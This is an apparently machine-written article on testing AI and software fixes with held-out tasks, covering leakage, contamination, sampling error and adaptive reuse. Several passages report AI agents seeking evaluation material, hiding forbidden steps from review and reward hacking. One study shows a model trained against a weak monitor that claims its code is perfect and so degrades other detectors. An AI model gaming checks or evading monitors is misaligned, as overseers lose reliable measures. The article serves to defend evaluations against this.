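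In a separate experiment, HyperAgents practised Combat on one fixed instance instead of a new random instance each time. It then scored 0.772 on new instances, compared with 1.433 after varied practice, and the gap was larger on harder instances. This is roughly what we would expect if the agent had fitted its only development task. The result was less clear on Hero, where fixed practice did slightly better at the original difficulty but worse on harder tasks, and all scores were low. Chen and colleagues also found that working on only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalised.

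Games suit this kind of experiment because their rules are explicit and new instances are easy to generate. Xu and colleagues present them as a complement to real-world tests, which seldom let an evaluator raise the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. But the check for duplicate tasks compares descriptions that include the random seed, so two tasks that count as different could in principle produce the same game.

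For most fixes, G1 and G2 are probably the most useful distances. A repair to one bug does not have to help with a different kind of task, so a failure at G3 is weak evidence that the repair overfits. Harder instances can also introduce difficulties unrelated to the original failure. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' engineering solutions scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases provided. But the hidden cases may deliberately cover different operating conditions, so the drop alone does not show that the models fitted their solutions to the provided cases.

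### Tasks on which nothing should change

So far, the held-out tasks have mostly been ones that the unrepaired system fails. An evaluator also needs tasks that the system already handles correctly, where a fix should not change its behaviour.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, explain why by dividing a program's possible inputs into those it handles wrongly and those it handles correctly. They call it incomplete fixing when a patch repairs only some of the first group, and regression introduction when it breaks some of the second. A patch can do both. Fix A is incomplete because it repairs only one leap day. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), an earlier version of the work, calls this the classical case, in which a patch uses specific values from the only failing test. Fix B repairs every leap day but introduces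 a regression on 29 February 1900.

The second kind of task can catch a cruder fix, such as fix E, which accepts 29 February in every year. Fix E passes the development task and would pass a held-out test on any real leap day, including those in 2028 and 2000. But it wrongly accepts 29 February 2023, which the unrepaired program rejected. Fix E removes the original failure by changing far too much, like the training that stopped a model from inventing references by making it give none.

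Such tasks are most useful near the edge of what the fix should affect. A booking for 29 February 2023 is a useful test because it differs from the development task only in the year, while a booking for 15 March checks very little. *ContraFix* (2026), which studies automated repair of security vulnerabilities, similarly recommends testing valid inputs near the boundary as well as malicious ones, so that a patch cannot pass by rejecting legitimate inputs.

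Self-improving agents can also lose abilities that nobody meant to change. In one experiment in *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent tried to improve its knowledge and raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 82% to 88%. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 53%, below the experiments' starting accuracy of 65.2%. Testing the agent on more held-out short factual questions would probably have shown only the improvement.

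If a fix is supposed to act only when something goes wrong, the evaluator can check that it does nothing otherwise. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studies a monitor that alerts an agent when a tool returns faulty data without an error message. The researchers ran 200 episodes with deliberate faults and 50 without, and the monitor issued no alerts in the clean episodes. Without the clean episodes, a monitor that always raised an alarm might have done well.

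These tasks are often easy to produce because the unrepaired system can supply the expected answers. To give a repair tool extra tests, Yu and colleagues ran a test generator on the faulty program and recorded the program's current behaviour as correct. The extra tests reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where the original patches had introduced them, but helped very little with incomplete fixes.

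The booking program shows why. A generator that tries 15 March correctly records an acceptance. If it tries 29 February 2028, it wrongly records a rejection, and the resulting test passes only if the bug remains. Yu and colleagues tried to discard such tests by looking for contradictions with developers' own tests, but this catches only some of them. An evaluator can therefore generate many no-change tasks, as long as she leaves out inputs that the bug affects. For tasks that the unrepaired system fails, she needs another source of correct answers.

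A large test set helps because a small one can detect only large losses. Chen and colleagues' check for lost capabilities, for example, could miss a fall of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

### Finding the cause when nobody knows it

Someone who knows the calendar rule can easily choose 1900 as a held-out date, but an evaluator testing an AI agent may have only a record of what the agent did and a guess about where it went wrong.

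Suppose that in every development task for the agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file, the file was large, its name closely resembled another file's, and the agent had last listed the folder many steps earlier. Any of these three features could be the cause. The evaluator can write three new tasks, each keeping one feature and dropping the other two, and run the unrepaired agent on each several times. If the agent deletes the wrong file only when the names are similar, the task with similar names probably shares the cause and can be held out. The other two can serve as tasks on which nothing should change. If the agent succeeds on all three, the failure may need a combination of features.

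*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process. For each failure, a language model proposes an explanation that covers what the agent did wrong or left out, when it happened, what condition triggered it and what would have corrected it. The system then builds "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving its report, a sibling might require it to query a database and save the results. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the error recurs.

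Huang and colleagues classify an error as a recurring behaviour of the agent if it appears in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with at least three tested. They tested 119 explanations, but 25 had too few siblings to judge. Among the other 94, the error met the criterion in 20 cases, recurred less often in 26 and did not recur in 48. A plausible explanation of one failure was therefore usually not a sound basis for choosing a held-out task.

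Some of the 48 explanations may still have correctly described an error that occurs only occasionally. The 20 successes are also not conclusive, because every sibling kept the suspected trigger, so an agent that made the same error on every task would have met the criterion too. Tasks without the trigger, like the extra ones in the file-deletion example, would help to rule this out.

Sibling tasks are hard to write. Over 1,451 rounds of building test tasks, an AI reviewer found 565 in which a shortcut could pass without the intended work. In 255 rounds, the grading required something the instructions did not mention, which could make a sound fix fail.

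An evaluator with many recorded failures can instead group them by cause, give the proposer some from each group and hold back the rest. Grouping them by outcome would not work as well. Huang and colleagues grouped 961 failures by cause and compared the groups with eight fixed categories. One category, incomplete work, contained 264 failures from 163 different groups. Some agents had planned an action without taking it, for instance, while others had stopped before delivering a file. If the proposer worked on one failure in this category and the evaluator held back another, the two would often have different causes.

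Group size depends heavily on how strictly the failures are sorted. When Huang and colleagues dropped their check on the overall similarity of each group, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 failures. At a very strict setting, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure, so the rest had no second failure to hold out. Human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures, but they did not reject about one in six descriptions taken from similar groups, so even a careful description of a cause can be too loose to separate similar failures.

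Gao and colleagues match tasks by the procedures that help to solve them. They collected records of several AI models attempting 2,605 tasks in four areas, including web research and software engineering, then used language models and human experts to identify reusable procedures. They did not link tasks that shared only a topic or a vague step such as "debug". After they excluded tasks that had no suitable procedure in common with another task, 1,108 remained. From these they built a set in which every test task shares a procedure with at least one training task. Agents that received curated descriptions of the procedures did better on the test tasks in all four areas, which suggests that the linked tasks do share useful procedures.

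For a software bug with a known fix, a more direct check is to apply the fix and then remove it. If both tasks pass with the fix and fail again without it, they probably share a cause. The evidence is weaker if the fix bundles several unrelated changes, since one may repair the first task and another the second.

Inferring a cause from a few development results is risky. In *Outcome Monitors*, when the fault was a value of the wrong type, one model completed 6 of 9 development tasks without the monitor and 8 of 9 with it. When a field was missing, the monitor made no difference. On held-out tasks, completions with the monitor fell from 13 to 11 of 16 for wrong types and rose from 12 to 14 of 16 for missing fields. Differences of two tasks could easily be chance, so neither sample supports a conclusion about which fault the monitor helps with.

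If the cause remains uncertain, it is better to hold out several tasks that each differ from the development tasks in a different way. For the file-deletion agent, one task might use small files, another might use a freshly listed folder, and a third might ask the agent to move files instead of deleting them. A fix that depends on file size will probably fail on the first task, even if it works on the other two. The evaluator should run the unrepaired agent on all three beforehand, because a task that agent already completes reliably cannot show that the fix removed the failure.

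## Keeping the held-out task out of reach

A held-out task works only while the proposer knows nothing specific about it. Leakage occurs when information about the held-out tasks reaches the proposer by any route, and it can happen without anyone copying a file. As the earlier calculation showed, even a suspected leak makes a pass less convincing.

### Files the proposer can open

The simplest leak is a task, answer key or grading script in a folder that the proposer can read. The leak may show up in the proposer's logs, or in a fix that mentions a name or value found only in the held-out tasks. Capable agents sometimes look for evaluation material on their own, so blocking access with file permissions is safer than telling them not to look.

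A separate user account can enforce those permissions, and a separate machine enforces them more firmly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces, and the agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a score. Chen and colleagues also withheld the test examples themselves. Their agents submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it on those examples.

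A proposer can still exploit patterns in unlabelled examples. In one of Wen and colleagues' datasets, the task was to judge whether pieces of code were correct. The agents worked out how to group the code by the AI model that had written it, and which groups were more often correct. That shortcut would not work on code from other sources.

A separate machine also creates a risk, because the evaluator has to run the fix. A code patch or a rewritten harness is a program, and it could read the answers during its own test. The evaluator should therefore run the fix in one place and compare its outputs with the answers in another. Model weights are safer, since they cannot open files by themselves. The drawbacks are that someone has to maintain a second system, and the proposer cannot investigate a crash that happens only there.

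### Project history that contains the fix

Evaluators often build held-out tasks from real bugs that developers have already fixed. They reset the project to the version just before the fix, but later versions may remain in the same folder. Git, which most software projects use to record changes, keeps each saved version, or commit, until someone removes it.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the official fixes in the test environments of SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages. The code that built these environments removed later commits from Python projects, but for projects in other languages it removed only the link to the online copy. They removed the remaining later commits and compared eight models' scores on 300 tasks before and after. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 percentage points, Kimi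 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. They ran each model only once per condition, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the same problem in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 public repair tasks. The last column below gives the share of tasks that an agent solved after displaying the exact commit containing the fix.

| Model | Solved, later history present | Solved, later history removed | Change (points) | Displayed the fix and solved |
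|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 | 0.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 | 5.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.1 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 | 0.2% |

The leak affects rankings as well as scores. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points when the later history is present and trails by 3.1 points when it is absent. The last column is a lower bound, because an agent can learn the same thing from a nearby commit or by comparing two branches of the project. The small rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably ordinary variation between runs.

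A leak like this can make a worthless fix appear to generalise. When the same researchers added an instruction to read a file's history before editing it, the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the instruction, and with later history removed, the model solved 49.7%. If a proposer had added that instruction to an agent's prompt, the score would have risen on the development tasks and on any held-out tasks with the same leak. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since a project's earlier history often helps to explain a bug, but the held-out test could not have shown how much of it was.

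Earlier commits can also reveal the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a security bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line for line. When a bug is a regression, an old commit may already contain the fix, so deleting only the later commits is not always enough. The researchers' standard set-up replaces the whole history with a single commit. This prevents the leak, but it also removes information that a programmer would normally use, such as why someone wrote a line the way they did.

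In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the researchers instead forbid two Git commands that display history. Where they can't block the commands, they search the logs afterwards and count a successful run as a failure if either command appears. This rule penalises an agent that looked at harmless history and misses other commands that show the same changes.

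Cleaning the history may not be enough either. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, points out that the test environment can contain other clues, such as a copy of the program installed after the developers had fixed the bug.

### Training data that contains the benchmark

An AI proposer may have seen a public held-out task during training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for this on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already judged no longer a reliable measure of frontier coding ability. The researchers gave each model a task's identifier and a few details from the bug report, but no code or tests. Human experts then decided whether to reveal more details or ask for more specific recall.

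Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and could recall parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. Recall of the patch or tests is more convincing evidence, since a model might sometimes guess the right file from the bug report alone.

Contamination does not always produce a false gain. If the same model attempts the held-out tasks before and after a fix, what it has memorised about them may inflate both scores, which leaves less room for the fix to show an improvement. A false gain is more likely when the proposer has memorised the tasks, because it can build their answers into the fix.

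File permissions cannot stop a model from recalling tasks it saw in training, so the evaluator needs tasks that are newer than the training data. To get such tasks, *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) froze two software projects at the last commit before a chosen cutoff date and used 50 later code changes from each project. An evaluator can use the date the proposer submits the final fix as the cutoff, since nobody can fit a fix to a bug that does not yet exist. If a model has since been retrained, the tasks must also be newer than that training.

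Using new tasks causes delay, because the evaluator must wait for new bugs or write the tasks herself. New tasks have also had less checking than old ones. They may be harder or easier, so she needs to run the unrepaired system on them too. A program can generate tasks immediately, but they will probably vary only in the ways its author thought of.

### Benchmarks the proposer can look up

A proposer with web access can look up a public benchmark by name, even if it doesn't remember the contents. Chen and colleagues' agents searched the web before choosing each new method. The agents' briefing named the benchmarks that determined their score but included no examples from them, and it did not mention the held-out benchmark.

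Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents find a benchmark online while answering its questions. They used six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of leakage. In the mildest, a search returns links to pages about the benchmark. In the next, the agent retrieves the question or its source passage without the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves the answer as well.

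Each grade needs a different check. Wang and colleagues matched web addresses for the first and measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question for the second. For the third, they asked a language model whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer. On one hand-labelled question set, this last check raised no false alarms but missed 17% of the answer leaks.

The main agent that Wang and colleagues tested found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. It got about 98% of those questions right, compared with 87% of the full set. But it could answer 72% of the set without web access, so it would often have been right without finding the answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated overall scores by up to 4%, assuming that the questions with and without leaks were equally difficult.

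Blocking web access closes this route, and Zheng and colleagues allowed only the connections needed to run the model. The researchers who banned Git commands acknowledge that some bug reports link to pages or images the agent needs, but they decided that the risk of leakage outweighed the loss of access. Logging every search instead preserves access, but someone then has to read the logs.

A private test set held by a third party protects against search and memory, as long as it stays private. But the developer has to hand over an unreleased fix and trust someone else's grading. Outsiders also can't check the tasks for mistakes, so a faulty test may keep rejecting sound fixes for a long time.

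### Scores and error messages

The evaluator's reports can leak held-out tasks. For example, the error message "29 February 1900 should be rejected" reveals a whole task and its answer. Shorter reports reveal less, and the difference is easy to calculate.

Suppose the evaluator tests a fix on 100 held-out dates. A list of which dates the fix got right carries up to 100 bits of information, one per date. The number of correct answers has only 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit.

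These small amounts add up. Sixteen total scores could in principle carry as much information as one full list, though a proposer would usually extract far less. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and saw reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. They found that a cap on submissions helped only if it was as tight as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents just budgeted their submissions more carefully.

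Chen and colleagues' evaluator gave the agents a score for each development benchmark and a pass or fail on general abilities, but no result from the held-out benchmark.

A proposer who learns only that a fix failed cannot tell whether the fix overfits, whether it crashes on an unusual input, or whether the test is faulty. The proposer may then abandon a sound idea because of a trivial mistake. One compromise is for someone on the evaluator's side to study the failure and write a new development task that exposes the same weakness. This gives the proposer something to work on, but the held-out task is no longer independent of the fix and should be replaced.

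### People who see the results

Suppose a manager reads the held-out results for the booking program, notices failures in century years, and advises the team to recheck the calendar rule. She has revealed none of the test dates, but the held-out tasks have still influenced the next fix. Access logs will not record this influence. One sign of it is a held-out score that keeps rising while scores on newly written tasks do not.

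Choosing between finished fixes has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues picked the one of their leading methods with the highest held-out score for further testing. They acknowledged that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice, and used a separate audit of the model's behaviour as the final test.

Developers can also do this by accident while training a model. Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that there are many ways to put training pressure on behaviour that developers meant to hold out. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Developers' own evaluations can then badly mislead them.

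The usual safeguard is to have someone outside the project run the held-out test and report only whether the fix passed. But then the people most able to understand the failures can't see them. It also helps to record who saw which results, because the record shows which later decisions those results could have influenced.

Reviewing the fix for task-specific content can catch some leaks after they happen. The reviewer looks for dates, file names or phrases that match the held-out tasks and that nothing in the development tasks explains. For a retrained model, the reviewer has to read the training code and data instead of the weights. Chen and colleagues gave this job to an AI model, which rejected any method that used benchmark data. Any later edit to the code needed new approval. Some of their agents tried to hide forbidden steps from the review, so review is not enough by itself. A reviewer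 must also know the held-out tasks to recognise their content, and so could leak them too.

### Losing independence without a leak

A held-out measure can stop working even if nobody has revealed anything about it. In 2026, researchers at Aether Research tested whether training a model to satisfy one detector of bad behaviour damages other detectors not used in the training. Earlier researchers had named this effect feedback spillover.

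The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming problems where it earned reward for passing a public test. It could cheat by writing the expected answer into its code. In most runs, it also lost reward based on how suspicious a detector rated its work. Some detectors were monitors, which are other language models that read the code, with or without the reasoning behind it. The rest were probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity. Their input came from a frozen copy of the original model processing the text, so they could get worse only if the text changed.

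The researchers trained against one detector at a time and measured how well each detector could still distinguish cheating from honest code:

d′ = (average suspicion of cheating − average suspicion of honest code) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A d′ of 0 means that the detector cannot tell them apart.

In one run, the team trained the model against a weak monitor that read both its reasoning and its code. The model began to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which fooled the weak monitors. The d′ of a stronger monitor that was not used in training fell from 3.75 to 1.25, meaning that the chance it would rate a random cheating answer as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. The probes, which were also not used in training, could no longer distinguish the two at all, because honest code now looked as suspicious as cheating.

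This run shows how large the effect can be and is not an average. Across the experiments, training against weak monitors seemed to degrade the probes, and training against a probe degraded the monitors. Training against a strong monitor improved most of the other detectors. Most detectors also got slightly worse when no detector affected the reward, so the researchers subtracted that decline before comparing the results. They used only one model and one set of problems over a few dozen runs, and many of the estimates are very uncertain. The results therefore do not predict which detectors will fail elsewhere, but they show that keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will stay accurate.

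An evaluator could easily mistake a failing detector for a successful fix, because both can lower suspicion scores after training and the access logs show no leak. She needs to test the detector on answers from the retrained model, using another method to establish which are cheating. In some runs, a detector's suspicion scores fell but still separated cheating answers from the rest, so a threshold set before training would miss cheating that a new threshold could catch.

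The researchers found that detectors tended to degrade gradually, so a few checks during training might give a warning. But if developers use those checks to decide which runs to continue, they start selecting for models that pass the held-out detector.

### Whether to tell the proposer about the check

Chen and colleagues did not tell their agents about the held-out benchmark, but several of the prompts in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* warn the agent that hidden tests exist. One tells it to check edge cases that the visible tests may not cover. Only some models' prompts included the warning, so the scores do not show whether it helped.

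A proposer that expects to be tested on unseen tasks has a reason to look for the cause of a failure. In the booking example, it might look up the calendar rule instead of adding an exception for 2024. Telling the proposer about the check does not by itself make an overfitted fix more likely to pass, as long as the proposer cannot work out what the tasks are.

However, the proposer may then try to guess the hidden dates. Guessing that they include 1900 does no harm if it leads the proposer to the full calendar rule, but it could equally lead it to add one more exception. A proposer might also be careful only when it expects a test. A pass would then be good evidence about this fix but weaker evidence about its untested fixes. An evaluator who wants to know how a loop normally behaves therefore has some reason not to tell the proposer about the test.

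The check's existence is hard to keep secret over many rounds. A proposer that keeps notes between sessions can infer that there is a hidden test when the evaluator rejects a fix that passed every visible one. For most fixes, it is probably better to tell the proposer only that there will be a held-out check. The proposer of fix B would know where to add an exception from even a hint that the check covers century years.

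## How many held-out tasks are needed and how often they can be reused

A score on held-out tasks is partly luck, even if nothing about the tasks has leaked. A fix that would pass half of all related tasks might pass 24 of the evaluator's 40, or only 16. Using more tasks reduces this error, but later results become less trustworthy as more results are reported from the same tasks.

### Sampling error

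Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody sees. The evaluator wants the pass rate on the larger set, and the standard error measures how far the sample's pass rate typically falls from it. For pass-or-fail tasks,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points with 40 tasks and 3.5 points with 200. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A score of 50% therefore means roughly 35% to 65% with 40 tasks, and 43% to 57% with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

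The formula doesn't work when a fix passes every task, because it then gives an error of zero. A fix that passes all n tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, which is 7.5% for 40 tasks and 1.5% for 200.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller measured the effect of ignoring relatedness on a set of 2,500 mathematics questions, made up of 250 questions that each appear in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones. Held-out tasks from the same template or code repository probably have the same problem.

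### Comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks

An evaluator usually cares less about a fix's score than about how much it improves on the unrepaired system. If she tests the old version on one set of 200 tasks and the new version on another, both errors count, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. If both versions attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck cancels. For pass-or-fail tasks,

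standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where b is the number of tasks that only the new version passes and c is the number that only the old version passes.

Suppose the old version passes 100 of 200 tasks and the new one passes 112, a gain of 6 points. If each version attempted a different set of tasks, a gain of that size could easily be luck. But if both attempted the same 200 tasks, and the new one passed 16 that the old one failed and failed 4 that the old one passed, the standard error of the gain is only 2.2 points. The gain is then 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. If both attempted the same 40 tasks, and the new one passed three that the old one failed and failed one that the old one passed, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is weak evidence even though the comparison is paired.

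The same formula can estimate how many tasks a test needs. Suppose a fix would turn 8% of tasks from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail. An evaluator who runs both versions on the same tasks needs about 210 of them for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If she used separate tasks for each version, she would need about 1,080 for each.

### Why many runs of one task do not replace many tasks

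An AI agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so it is tempting to run a few tasks many times. Miller splits the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Here K is the number of runs of each task. Increasing K reduces only the error due to variation between runs of the same task. In Miller's example, the tasks' true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance is 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 between runs. The table shows four ways to divide 200 runs among tasks under that assumption.

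| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 200 | 29 |

Even unlimited runs of 40 tasks would leave an error of 4.6 points, more than one run each of 200 tasks.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions. Pairing can remove much of the question noise. Answer noise is then a larger share of what remains, and repeated runs reduce it.

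### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a loop produces 150 candidate fixes, each with the same true pass rate as the baseline, 50%. The evaluator scores each candidate on 200 tasks, and the scores vary independently. Each candidate has a 99.55% chance of scoring 59% or less, so the chance that all 150 do is 0.9955¹⁵⁰, or about 0.51. The best candidate therefore scores more than 59% about half the time, and on average it looks about 9 points better than the baseline by luck alone.

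More generally, the expected bias for k candidates is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.65 for 150 and 3.2 for 1,000.

| Worthless candidates | Bias with 40 tasks | With 200 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 150 | 21 points | 9 points | 4 points |
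| 1,000 | 26 points | 11 points | 5 points |

If some candidates really are better, the top scorer is more likely to be one of them, but its score will still tend to be too high. Rerunning an unchanged method and reporting its best score produces the same bias.

The bias is smaller when candidates resemble each other. Edits to the same program tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises the baseline's score along with theirs. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias relative to the baseline is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The 9-point bias falls to about 6.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.2 at 0.8.

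*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would cut the 9 points to about 6.

An evaluator who compares several fixes also needs a stricter standard of evidence, because six fixes make 15 pairs to compare. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of versions and applies them to six language models. He concludes that claims about how the models rank need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

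### When each score shapes the next proposal

All 150 candidates in that example could have existed before the first test. For candidates fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a simple bound:

chance that any of k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With n held-out tasks, the probability that a single score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). With k candidates, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. To be 95% sure that the scores of 150 candidates are all within 5 points of the truth, an evaluator needs about 1,740 tasks. Testing 1,500 candidates raises that only to about 2,200.

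In a loop, however, the proposer sees the score of one candidate before writing the next. This is adaptive reuse, and the bound no longer applies because it assumes that each candidate is independent of the sampled tasks. A candidate shaped by earlier scores on those tasks is partly fitted to them.

Blum and Hardt show how much repeated scoring on the same held-out set can inflate a result. Suppose the set is 200 bookings to accept or reject, and a proposer who knows nothing about calendars submits 150 random lists of answers. The proposer keeps the lists that scored above 50% and answers each booking by a majority vote among them. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list gets about 69% of the 200 bookings right, compared with about 59% for the best single list, but the proposer would still be guessing on any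 other bookings.

Mania and colleagues explain that the error for k fixed candidates tested on n tasks grows in proportion to √(log k ÷ n), but a strategy like this one can make it grow in proportion to √(k ÷ n). In the worst case, keeping the error the same when the number of submissions doubles requires doubling the number of tasks.

A loop that keeps every edit that raised the held-out score, then merges those edits, can overfit to the held-out tasks even if the proposer doesn't intend it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst who makes a similar mistake with ordinary methods. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and the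 held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, even though that set contained 10,000 examples.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which sits between the proposer and the held-out tasks. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. The proposer submits a fix, and the algorithm scores it on both the development tasks and the held-out tasks.
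2. The algorithm checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the development score, which the proposer already has.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score plus some fresh noise, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A fix that scores 80% on the development tasks and 78% on the held-out tasks will usually get the reply "80%", so the proposer learns only that the gap is small. If the held-out score is 60%, the reply might be 61%, and the budget falls by one. The noise limits how much any single held-out task can affect the replies, a property called differential privacy, so the proposer can't gradually fit a fix to individual tasks.

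Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until overfitted fixes have used up the budget. The total number of fixes submitted can grow exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, as long as the number of overfitted fixes grows more slowly than the square of the number of tasks.

The guarantee is much less useful for held-out sets of typical size. For a tolerance of 10 points, 150 submissions, a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the theorem as stated requires about 14 million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, with looser settings and 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout prevented overfitting and still let the analyst find real patterns when there were some.

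Thresholdout is also less suitable when the evaluator has deliberately chosen held-out tasks that are harder than the development tasks, because even a sound fix may then show a large gap between the two sets and use up the budget.

A related algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no to questions such as whether the gap exceeds 10 points. It limits both the number of questions and the number of yes answers. When almost every answer is no, the proposer learns very little.

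### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public ranking. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points, and keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step, the organiser rounds its score to a multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old record again. If the record is 60%, an entrant who scores 63% sees "60%" and can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse than the record.

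The guarantee covers only the record, which stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. The largest error is at most proportional to (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n tasks. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k ÷ n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

The proof relies on counting the submissions an entrant could make. With a step of 5 points, the record can rise only about 20 times, and all the other replies repeat the old record. This limits the number of different sequences of replies an entrant could receive. Each sequence determines the next submission, so Blum and Hardt can list every submission that could occur. The list is long, but it does not depend on the held-out tasks, so the simple bound for fixed candidates applies to it.

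This proof requires about 42,000 tasks to keep the total error within 10 points for 150 submissions with 95% confidence. That is far fewer than 14 million, but more than most evaluators of fixes will have.

Blum and Hardt's practical version does not require choosing a step size. It publishes a new score only if the gain over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They call this test a heuristic because it ignores adaptive reuse and the number of comparisons. Their majority-vote attack still produced only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the practical version produced nearly the same ranking as the organisers' method.

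Several proposers who share what they learn can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. A team that runs ten agents in parallel should therefore have them share one record and one submission limit.

### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

Around 2019, several studies found much less overfitting from reuse than these bounds allow. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. The models were less accurate on the new images but ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, whereas heavy overfitting would have made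 the gains on the new sets smaller.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set while they work, and their scores on a private part determine the winner. The two scores matched closely in most competitions. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one point.

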